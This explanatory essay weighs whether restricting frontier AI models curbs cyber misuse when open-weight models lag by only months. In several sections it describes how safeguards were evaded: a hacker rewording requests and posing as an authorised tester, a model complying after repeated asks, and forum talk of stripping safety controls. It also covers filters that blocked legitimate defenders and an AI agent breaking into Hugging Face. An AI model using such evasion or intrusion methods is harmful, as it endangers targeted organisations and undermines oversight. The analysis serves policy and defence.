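# Does restricting frontier AI models reduce misuse when older, cheaper models already suffice?

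## Frontier models, commodity models and the ways access is restricted

AI companies sometimes limit who may use their most capable models, or for what, to keep criminals and hostile states from using them to break into computers, defraud people or build weapons. Governments have started to do the same through export rules. These limits can also hinder security staff and researchers, who often need to ask for the same things as attackers. How much misuse the limits prevent depends on what attackers do when they are blocked. If a company's filter stops a criminal from getting the best available model to write code for breaking into a hospital's network, the criminal may give up, and the restriction has prevented an attack. But the criminal may instead download a model that is a few months behind, make the same request and go ahead, in which case the restriction has only delayed the attack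 by an afternoon.

People disagree about which outcome is typical, and some of the disagreement comes from loose use of a few words.

### Frontier, commodity and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In December 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models, with 368 points on a general index of ability.

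Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring a provider uses to try to stop harmful use. Mythos is available only to organisations that apply for it and pass a check. An attacker who is refused Mythos can usually still open an account and use Fable, but not its ability to hack.

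A commodity model is less capable than frontier models, and almost anyone can use it cheaply, either by downloading it or through a service that supervises its customers loosely. Most of the commodity models relevant here are open-weight, which means that their developers have published the weights and anyone can download and run them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for the rarer case where the developer also publishes the training data and code.

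The strongest open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released a model with the same score on Raschka's index. The time between a frontier model's release and the release of a commodity model of equal ability is called the lag. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, the lag was 175 days. The index measures general ability, and the lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter.

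These models are also cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's price. The gap can be far wider in simulated attacks, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs to measure hacking ability. At list prices, a long run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (The $1.19 model also got the least far.)

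A company that runs its own model can monitor what customers ask, repair a filter, ban an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back and loses those controls, and users can remove the refusals that training put in. When DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a task, AISI's testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times. *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) explains that other companies can also host an open-weight model. A person without suitable hardware can therefore rent it from whichever host checks its customers least.

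### The five stages of an intrusion

Security specialists break an attack down into the steps an attacker must complete, a sequence they call a kill chain. Several standard versions exist, but five stages are enough here.

1. Finding targets. The attacker looks up a company's staff and suppliers, or scans the internet for machines that run outdated software.
2. Entry. Somebody opens a deceptive email, a stolen password still works, or the attacker exploits a flaw in software that faces the internet.
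3. Spreading inside. The first machine seldom holds anything valuable. The attacker collects more passwords, gains administrator rights and moves from machine to machine.
4. Theft or damage. The attacker copies files, encrypts them so that the owner cannot read them, or installs a hidden way back in.
5. Turning the result into money or intelligence. A criminal negotiates a ransom, sells the data and launders the proceeds. A spy sorts, translates and reads what the operation brought home.

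An attack fails if any stage of it fails, so a model makes a difference only if it gets the attacker past the stage where they would otherwise have stopped. A gang that can already break into networks but cannot launder a ransom gains little from a model that writes better exploits. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack and put their safeguards there (*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026).

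By 2025, AI was already helping attackers at most stages of an attack. In May of that year, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that attackers were "almost certainly" using it to research victims, look for flaws, deceive people into granting access, write basic malware and process stolen data. That list doesn't include spreading inside a network, which testers have since concentrated on. One of AISI's simulated networks has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. But the test starts with the attacker already inside the network, has no active defenders, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off an alarm. The last stage is even harder to test because a simulated company can't be made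 to pay a ransom.

### Known vulnerabilities and zero-days

Much of the argument about restriction depends on the difference between two kinds of software flaw that attackers can use to break in. A known vulnerability is a flaw that is already public and usually has a fix. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An exploit is code that takes advantage of either kind.

A known vulnerability works only against owners who have not installed the fix. There are always many of these, including small firms with no technical staff and hospitals that cannot switch a machine off. For the attacker, moving quickly and reaching many targets matter more than insight, because someone else has already found and described the flaw. The NCSC reported that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and expected AI to shorten it further.

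A zero-day works even against a system with every update installed, and finding one has traditionally taken rare skill. Nearly every large AI company therefore treats a model's ability to find zero-days as a sign that it is dangerous, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed this ability in September 2026. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system's kernel and built working exploits for them, and that OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for any of its models.

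Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports mixed evidence on how much better the best model is at finding software flaws than the next one down. Anthropic had its models search for 1,829 flaws that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, so the lesser model catches most of what the better one does. Yet a security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The two results are compatible, because once defenders have cleaned software with an earlier model, the flaws that remain are the ones that model missed. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla who has used successive Claude models to harden the Firefox browser, said that each round left fewer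 and subtler bugs.

### The kinds of restriction

A restriction is any measure that limits who can use a model or what they can use it for. The bluntest is to withhold release, which keeps the model from every defender as well as every attacker who cannot steal it. Developers seldom go quite that far. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. Withholding one company's model does not limit access to the models that other companies publish.

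Glasswing was an early form of vetted access, in which a provider releases a model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) turns this into a standing scheme with three tiers, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work. OpenAI takes a similar approach. It planned a broad release for Astra but kept the strongest hacking abilities for a limited group of testers, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised model for trusted defenders.

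Vetting keeps out anonymous criminals but is less effective against impostors. According to the Frontier Model Forum, applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, honest organisations have dishonest staff, and manual checks do not scale. Leakage is the share of attackers who obtain a restricted model despite the restriction. Strict vetting also shuts out small organisations that cannot manage the application. Anthropic has partly solved this problem by selling a use of the model without direct access to it. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's business customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code for flaws through a product named Claude Security, even if they are outside the verification scheme.

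Everybody else faces refusals and filters. Developers train a model to decline harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about hacking, Anthropic sends it to the next best model, the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead.

The filters are hard to beat. Before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic concedes that preventing them completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. A filter also can't tell what the user intends. An attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several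 accounts, while an honest programmer can trigger the filter by accident. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If so, most of the requests it no longer blocks were presumably harmless.

Account bans come later, after the provider has noticed a pattern. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to help detect such patterns. A banned user can open another account, so providers have begun to ask for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical identity document with a photograph and sometimes a live selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes such checks as part of an appeals process for flagged accounts, an alternative to suspending them outright. These checks make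 it harder to open a second account, but they don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, because that requires no account.

Governments use export controls to restrict companies within their reach. The United States used them in June 2026 over a jailbreak of Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). China's commerce ministry has proposed that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad. The draft rule would automatically approve open-source technology, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), so it would leave downloads largely unaffected. The same article describes a US order that bars DeepSeek from federal civilian procurement, but the order doesn't affect what attackers download. Export controls also cannot recall copies that people have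 already downloaded.

### Which attack, which target, which attacker

Whether commodity models suffice depends on the attack, the target and the attacker. AI companies already make these distinctions when they set risk thresholds. In the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected, Microsoft rates a model medium risk if it helps an unskilled person with phishing or other low-level deception. It reserves "critical" for a model that helps an unskilled person find and exploit major flaws, or helps a well-funded expert beat a hardened target.

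The hardness of the target can matter more than anything else, because a model that is good enough to attack one network can be useless against another. GLM-5.2 made respectable progress on a simulated network without active defenders. On AISI's most demanding simulated network, a hardened corporate one, GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 tests and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

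The quantity to estimate is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do with the next best tool available. It varies by attacker, as three hypothetical but ordinary examples show.

A crew that sends millions of phishing emails to harvest passwords can target anyone and needs only a tiny success rate. It needs fluent text in many languages and a supply of addresses, but no software flaw. It often skips the third stage because it sells the passwords to others who do the spreading. If Anthropic turns the crew away, it can write the same emails with an open-weight model, so the marginal risk of a frontier model is close to zero here, as is the benefit of restricting one.

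A ransomware group breaks into organisations, steals and encrypts their files and demands payment. It has to get through all five stages, and a better model could help it with several. But the group chooses its victims. If a well-run bank proves too hard, it can move on to a manufacturer that has not installed a fix from last spring, where a commodity model and a known vulnerability may be enough. The group can therefore keep operating without the frontier model, but with fewer victims within reach. How many fewer depends on how many organisations are weak enough to fall to the lesser tool. The group may also try to get access to the better model despite the restrictions. NCSC expected skilled criminals to work on getting around safeguards and then to sell the resulting tools to novices as a service.

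A state unit that wants hidden access to a particular country's power grid, for use in a crisis years later, cannot switch to an easier target. It may need zero-days and must stay unnoticed for a long time, and these are the tasks where a frontier model should add most. But the unit employs people who can find zero-days, and it can also buy them or wait. In 2025, NCSC expected only highly capable states to get the full value out of AI in advanced operations in the near term. The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI companies' thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally leave out state units like this one, although these may be able to do the greatest harm. The grid may also be easier to break into than it sounds, since NCSC singled out poorly secured industrial control equipment as a likely target for attacks that use known vulnerabilities. If the unit finds a substation that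 runs on such equipment, a commodity model may be enough to break in, and the frontier model would matter only for the later stages of the operation.

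## The view that restriction does little because commodity models suffice

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Critics of restriction quickly cited these events, and two full statements of their case appeared within three weeks.

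In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security columnist Tom Uren (2026) writes, "Straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore." He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, write more about trade and national strategy than crime. They argue that the United States cannot stay ahead by denying its models to others, because the others will turn to Chinese open-weight models.

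Both rely on the substitution argument: someone who can't get one model will use another. For hacking, the argument is as follows.

1. Most victims fall to known vulnerabilities, stolen passwords or deception.
2. Commodity models are good enough for attacks of that kind.
3. An attacker who is refused one model will therefore switch to another.
4. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so the substitute will stay available.
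5. Defenders obey restrictions and attackers don't, so restriction mainly burdens defenders.

### How most break-ins start

The first step has the best evidence. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025. In breaches not caused by errors or insider misuse, attackers first got in through a software flaw 31% of the time, by phishing about 16% and with stolen credentials 13%. Stolen credentials played a part at some stage in 39%.

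Some of those software flaws will have been zero-days, but attackers had little need of them. The US government lists flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon checked more than 13,000 organisations against this list and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws present in their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix was 43 days. About 80% of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day dated from before 2024. A criminal who doesn't mind which company to rob can therefore find many victims using old, publicly listed flaws.

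Verizon also studied what attackers want from AI, using data on 793 people or groups that Anthropic had caught misusing Claude. It compared the techniques they asked about with a public catalogue of malware. Half of the observations involved a technique that at least 55 programs in the catalogue already used, and fewer than 2.5% involved one used by a single program or none. For much of this work, then, the attacker's next best tool may be malware that has existed for years rather than another model.

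These figures are getting old, though. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the breach data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and Verizon's team joked that its assessment of AI might be out of date by the time it was published.

### Whether attackers can switch

For the second step, Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model that came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. In that evaluation, Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren also judges that a hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could "easily" get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own machine, but he offers no test of this.

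The hacker in Uren's example was not very skilled, and frontier models filled in what he didn't know. But Uren says open-weight models speed up the work of *expert* users, and he concedes that attackers cannot yet simply ask one to run a whole campaign. An expert can make up for a weaker model's mistakes, which a novice may not notice. Switching to open-weight models could therefore be easiest for the attackers who need the least help, and filters on frontier models might still hold back some beginners.

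People switch models when they have a reason to. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. An attacker with similar skill and hardware could switch just as easily.

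Stephen Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they work offline, where there is little chance of moderation. *Model Panic*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to remove the model's safety controls.

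Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. That is good evidence that the substitutes are popular, but it mostly reflects ordinary developers, who may choose them because they are cheap. The June order at most affected the timing and marketing of GLM-5.2, since Z.ai can't have trained it overnight. The episode does show that a substitute was ready when the frontier models became unavailable.

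The fourth step is true of weights already released, but it doesn't guarantee that new ones will be. A month after his first column, Uren (2026) predicted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both Washington and Beijing would rein in open-weight releases and that their "golden age" was ending. If he is right, models already downloaded will remain in circulation but fall further behind the frontier each month. So far, new open-weight models have continued to appear, and China's draft export rule would largely spare them.

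### The burden on defenders

Security professionals objected to the June order mainly because of its effect on their own work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against it that nearly 150 security leaders signed. He told Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security firm Nozomi Networks, went further in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. He said, "Restricting access to advanced AI does not reduce cyber risk," because one must assume that adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones that are almost as powerful.

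R Street puts the outage at 18 days. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of American labs' own engineers. They probably overstate this, because their figure, up to 70% of technical staff, counts everyone born abroad, including those who have since become citizens.

The burden depends heavily on the kind of restriction. The June order took the models away from everybody. A vetted-access scheme is meant to give defenders the model while attackers wait, so complaints about the order don't automatically apply to it. They do apply when the scheme leaves some defenders out, or when someone needs help before the paperwork is done.

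### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

Another argument against restriction would hold even if attackers had no other model. Uren argues that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. A tester asks a model for the same things as a criminal, such as a list of exposed machines, an exploit for a server that lacks an update, or a way to collect passwords. The tester's work is legal because of a contract with the network's owner, which the model can't check.

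Filters miss some attackers and block some legitimate users. The hacker in Uren's column, who broke into at least 14 companies, told the models that he was doing an authorised test. They flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got around those by rewording his requests. The filters also locked out Hugging Face, which was the victim of an attack. A stricter filter will stop more people like the hacker, but it will also stop more people like Hugging Face's staff.

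The hacker got what he wanted from closed models made by two leading American companies, so he never had to switch to others. Some people cite his success as support for the substitution argument too, but it is evidence that the companies' filters let some misuse through. A better filter might have stopped him or at least sent him elsewhere.

This argument is strong against a filter that judges each request by its text alone, but a provider can also look at who is asking and what else the account has done. Anthropic does some of this, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It blocks requests with hardly any honest use, such as developing ransomware, and sends riskier requests that might come from either attackers or defenders through its verification programme. This moves the decision from the request to the person, where evidence of intent is easier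 to find. Impostors can still pass verification, and a company in the middle of an emergency may not have applied in time.

The same dispute exists outside security. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety is not a property of a model, and *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it. That reply seems to fit hacking well. If a request doesn't reveal its purpose, that is a reason to favor identity checks over other kinds of restriction.

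### A modest version and a strong one

People who say that commodity models suffice can mean two different things. The modest version is that most current attacks would continue much as before if attackers lost access to frontier models. It requires only that most attacks use familiar methods for which a commodity model or old malware is good enough, and there is good evidence for this.

The strong version is that no restriction on frontier models is worth having. That needs several further premises:

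- The attacks that do require a frontier model are too rare or too mild to matter.
- Commodity models catch up so fast that defenders can't make use of the delay.
- Every kind of restriction, from an export ban to an identity check, costs defenders more than it saves them.

The first of these is the weakest. Common attacks do not need frontier models, but we cannot infer from this whether rare, severe ones do. Counting breaches also gives a stolen customer list the same weight as a disabled power grid. Suppose 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. A restriction that stops only the $1 billion attack would prevent about 91% of the damage while leaving 99.9% of attacks untouched.

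Reasoning from common attacks has a further problem. Criminals use old flaws partly because new ones have been hard to find. If a model made zero-days easy to find and everyone could use it, the mix of attacks might change, and we can't estimate by how much from 2025 figures.

In Anthropic's data, the dangerous minority appears to behave differently from other misusers. Guru and colleagues examined 832 banned accounts and scored each for risk. Most sought help with preparatory work such as writing malware. Only 54 used Claude to spread inside a network, and their average score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The actor with the maximum score had broken into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It differed from them in using an agentic offensive framework, which is software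 that lets a language model plan and run the steps of an intrusion with little human input. Verizon's measure of rare techniques would miss this difference, because an operation can be unusual even when each of its steps is common.

A defender of the strong version can answer that even this ability spreads. Anthropic reported that campaign in November 2025, and GLM-5.2 has since matched Opus 4.5, a model from the end of that month, on one of AISI's simulated networks. The same group might now be able to run its campaign with a downloaded model. This is a fair point about last year's severe attacks, but it doesn't apply to attacks that need this year's best model. Uren himself cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months.

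The strongest version of this view is that small models can already do what frontier models are known for. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight models he tested found the best-known flaw. Only one model recovered the full reasoning behind a subtler flaw, and another reported that the code was sound. When he gave models the code with the best-known flaw fixed, most still reported a flaw.

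R Street treats this as proof that outsiders had matched Mythos with open models. But Fort, whose company AISLE sells a security system that can run on different models, says his tests don't show small models finding and exploiting such flaws from start to finish. He also says Mythos stands apart in the inventive part of building an exploit. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that the small models needed very detailed context, including which code to look at. Finding the right few lines in a huge program is much of the job, so Fort's result gives the first premise some support but doesn't establish it.

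Few people in this debate consistently hold the strong version of this view. Graylin and Rosenwasser grant that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor "real advantages" against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if its safeguards failed. Hugging Face says its experience of being attacked is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI's models carried out that attack during a test with their safeguards off. By July, Uren expected open-weight models to be capable of a similar attack before long, but he still opposed a ban on foreign ones because American defenders rely on them. If open-weight models could not yet carry out such an attack in July, frontier models still gave attackers an added capability at that point.

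### What they would do instead

Uren wants governments to plan for a world in which everybody has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He says they should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on tightening security in public bodies and private companies. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. R Street favours voluntary federal guidelines and a stronger American open-source industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world but regulate AI at home, and they cite China's pre-release reviews as proof that such rules need not stifle an industry. They oppose denying models to foreigners, which is a much narrower position than opposing restriction in general.

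Most of the security advice is old, such as installing updates, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and limiting what each account can do. Verizon adds a way to prioritize updates. The chance that attackers will return to a flaw within a month falls by about half after 30 days without attacks and keeps falling, so fixing a flaw under attack now should usually come before fixing one that attackers have stopped using.

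This would help against attackers using any model or none, and it doesn't require AI companies to drop their restrictions. But patching is slow. In every year that Verizon examined, 60% to 70% of the flaws on the government's list were still open a week after detection, despite new tools and official pressure. The median organisation also had more of these flaws to patch, 16 in 2025 compared with 11 in 2024. If Uren is right about what will soon be widely available, owners will have to patch much faster than they ever have.

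## The view that restriction buys time and withholds the most dangerous abilities

Most supporters of restriction accept that attackers will one day have models as good as today's best. OpenAI concedes in its cybersecurity action plan that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". Supporters argue that restriction gives defenders a head start and, for a time, keeps the worst attacks out of most people's reach. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models. They make four main arguments, and each depends on a condition that may not hold.

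### Time to prepare

While only closed models have a particular hacking ability, defenders with access to them can use it to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model arrives with the same ability and no lasting safeguards. AISI estimates that this period lasts four to seven months and calls it a "preparation time". In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives this head start as the reason for releasing his company's hacking abilities only to trusted defenders.

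A head start is worth having because many organisations run the same software, so when one defender finds a flaw, the maintainers can fix it for everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since fixed it, so an attacker who finds it next year with a downloaded model can use it only on machines without the update. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed this time.

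The argument holds only if defenders use the time to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Suppose they take 30 days to find a flaw and another 30 to write and test the fix. Installing it takes a median of 43 days, according to Verizon, so the total is 103 days, about two weeks less than a four-month lag. But half of installations take longer than the median, and many never happen. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. An owner who doesn't install updates may therefore be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

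Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That figure counts published fixes and doesn't show how many owners have installed them. Anthropic has said it will shift its support for defenders from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches, which is where the delay seems to be.

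Even Z.ai, an open-weight developer, has tried a short version of this. In August, it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is about a third of Verizon's 43 days, so the partners had time to find flaws, but most owners didn't have time to fix them.

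Critics also worry that restricting a model will give system owners a false sense of security. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says policymakers should assume that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models whatever the rules are. It argues that restriction at best delays determined hackers and at worst leaves defenders behind. Supporters can accept that restriction only delays such attackers, since a delay is all they promise. British officials have tried to prevent complacency by urging organisations to prepare before the delay ends. On 1 December the NCSC told them to expect open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, and to start patching internet-facing systems within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

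### Attacks that commodity models cannot carry out

Supporters of restriction argue that some attacks are possible only with the best models. If those models only did the same work a little faster, withholding them would achieve little. The clearest evidence comes from a joint test that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on the open-weight Kimi K3 in July. CAISI (2026) gave models 41 published flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and asked them to build exploits. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. With their safeguards off, the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

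If a closed model refused to produce such an exploit, an attacker would have gained little by switching to Kimi K3 unless they had the skill to finish the exploit by hand.

GPT-6 Astra went further in a test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). While exploiting 20 recent V8 flaws, as the test required, it also found and used two previously unknown ones. Both Astra models also beat the hardened network on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike in earlier networks, the testers had not planted a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

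The test overstates the models' abilities in some ways. Nobody was monitoring the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets and scored the model at 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the newest models seem to have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden. That matters for a state unit that wants to remain inside a power grid for years, because its work consists mostly of avoiding detection.

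This argument holds only if the gap lasts and attackers want to carry out attacks that only the restricted models make possible. The gap is already narrowing. Three weeks after the Kimi K3 test, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same V8 benchmark, which gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 78.0%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in the newsletter *The Batch*.

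Demand for the withheld abilities is harder to judge. In November the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit with AI were new, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Perhaps attackers don't need the abilities that companies are withholding, but we would also see them using only old weaknesses if restriction were working perfectly. We may learn which is true only when an open-weight model gains those abilities.

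### Records that let a provider see misuse

Anthropic could study 832 banned accounts because their owners had used Claude on its servers. Nobody has a similar record for a downloaded model.

Records also help against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. OpenAI says it now monitors high-risk users across a wider context than a single exchange, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that seem risky. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When one of the remaining requests, about one in twelve, gets through, the company can use its records to notice it afterwards and close the account.

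In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports these results and adds that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in tests of two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. But Google and xAI can repair their models for every user at once, and Z.ai can't do that for copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

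After the Hugging Face break-in, the company's staff could not tell which model had attacked them, or whether it was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. Willison recounts that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If a stranger had run the attack on downloaded weights, the model's developer would have had no way of knowing.

This works only while attackers stay on hosted models and someone reviews the records in time. Each refusal gives an attacker a reason to move to a model that nobody monitors, so a provider that wants to learn about attackers may do better to answer some low-risk requests and watch what comes next. The NCSC says some attackers buy access to hosted models through illegal resellers, so the provider may see the reseller's account but never identify the customer.

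This is a reason to keep a model hosted, but not to limit it to vetted users, since a company can also monitor use by the general public.

### Releases that nobody can undo

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, starts from the fact that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A developer that waits can still publish later, so waiting can be the better choice even if the model is probably safe.

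An example with invented numbers shows when it is worth delaying publication to test a model. Suppose publishing the model would bring benefits worth 10, with a 5% chance of also enabling harm worth 100. Publishing now is worth 5 on average, which is the benefit of 10 minus an expected harm of 5. Now suppose a month of testing would reduce the benefits by 1 but show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would publish only if the model is safe, gaining 9 in 95% of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average of 8.55. But if the testing reveals nothing and the developer publishes anyway, waiting is worth only 4 on average, less than publishing at once.

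The argument depends on learning something or on defences improving in the meantime. It also depends on what rivals do. If another company publishes an equally dangerous model during that month, the harm happens despite the delay.

Testing before release can reveal abilities the developer didn't aim for. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai more than doubled its previous model's score at building exploits without setting out to. According to the same article, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another group with enough money and skill could have done something similar. A test of GLM-5.2 in June measured what it could do then, but couldn't show how capable others might make it. Few criminals could match Z.ai's training, but a state might.

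A company can shut down a hosted model, so the argument from irreversibility is strong against publishing a dangerous model's weights but much weaker against selling access to it. The argument still partly applies to selling access, because an attacker keeps any zero-day found with the model before the company shuts the model down.

### Who chooses the defenders

Vetted access lets a few companies decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. When Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview, it gave access to named partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. Clem Delangue (2026), who runs Hugging Face, objected after the July break-in that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need powerful models. The companies that grant access also sell the models, and they benefit if customers think open alternatives are dangerous.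 *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter in *The Batch*, accuses "a few frontier labs" of promoting that belief.

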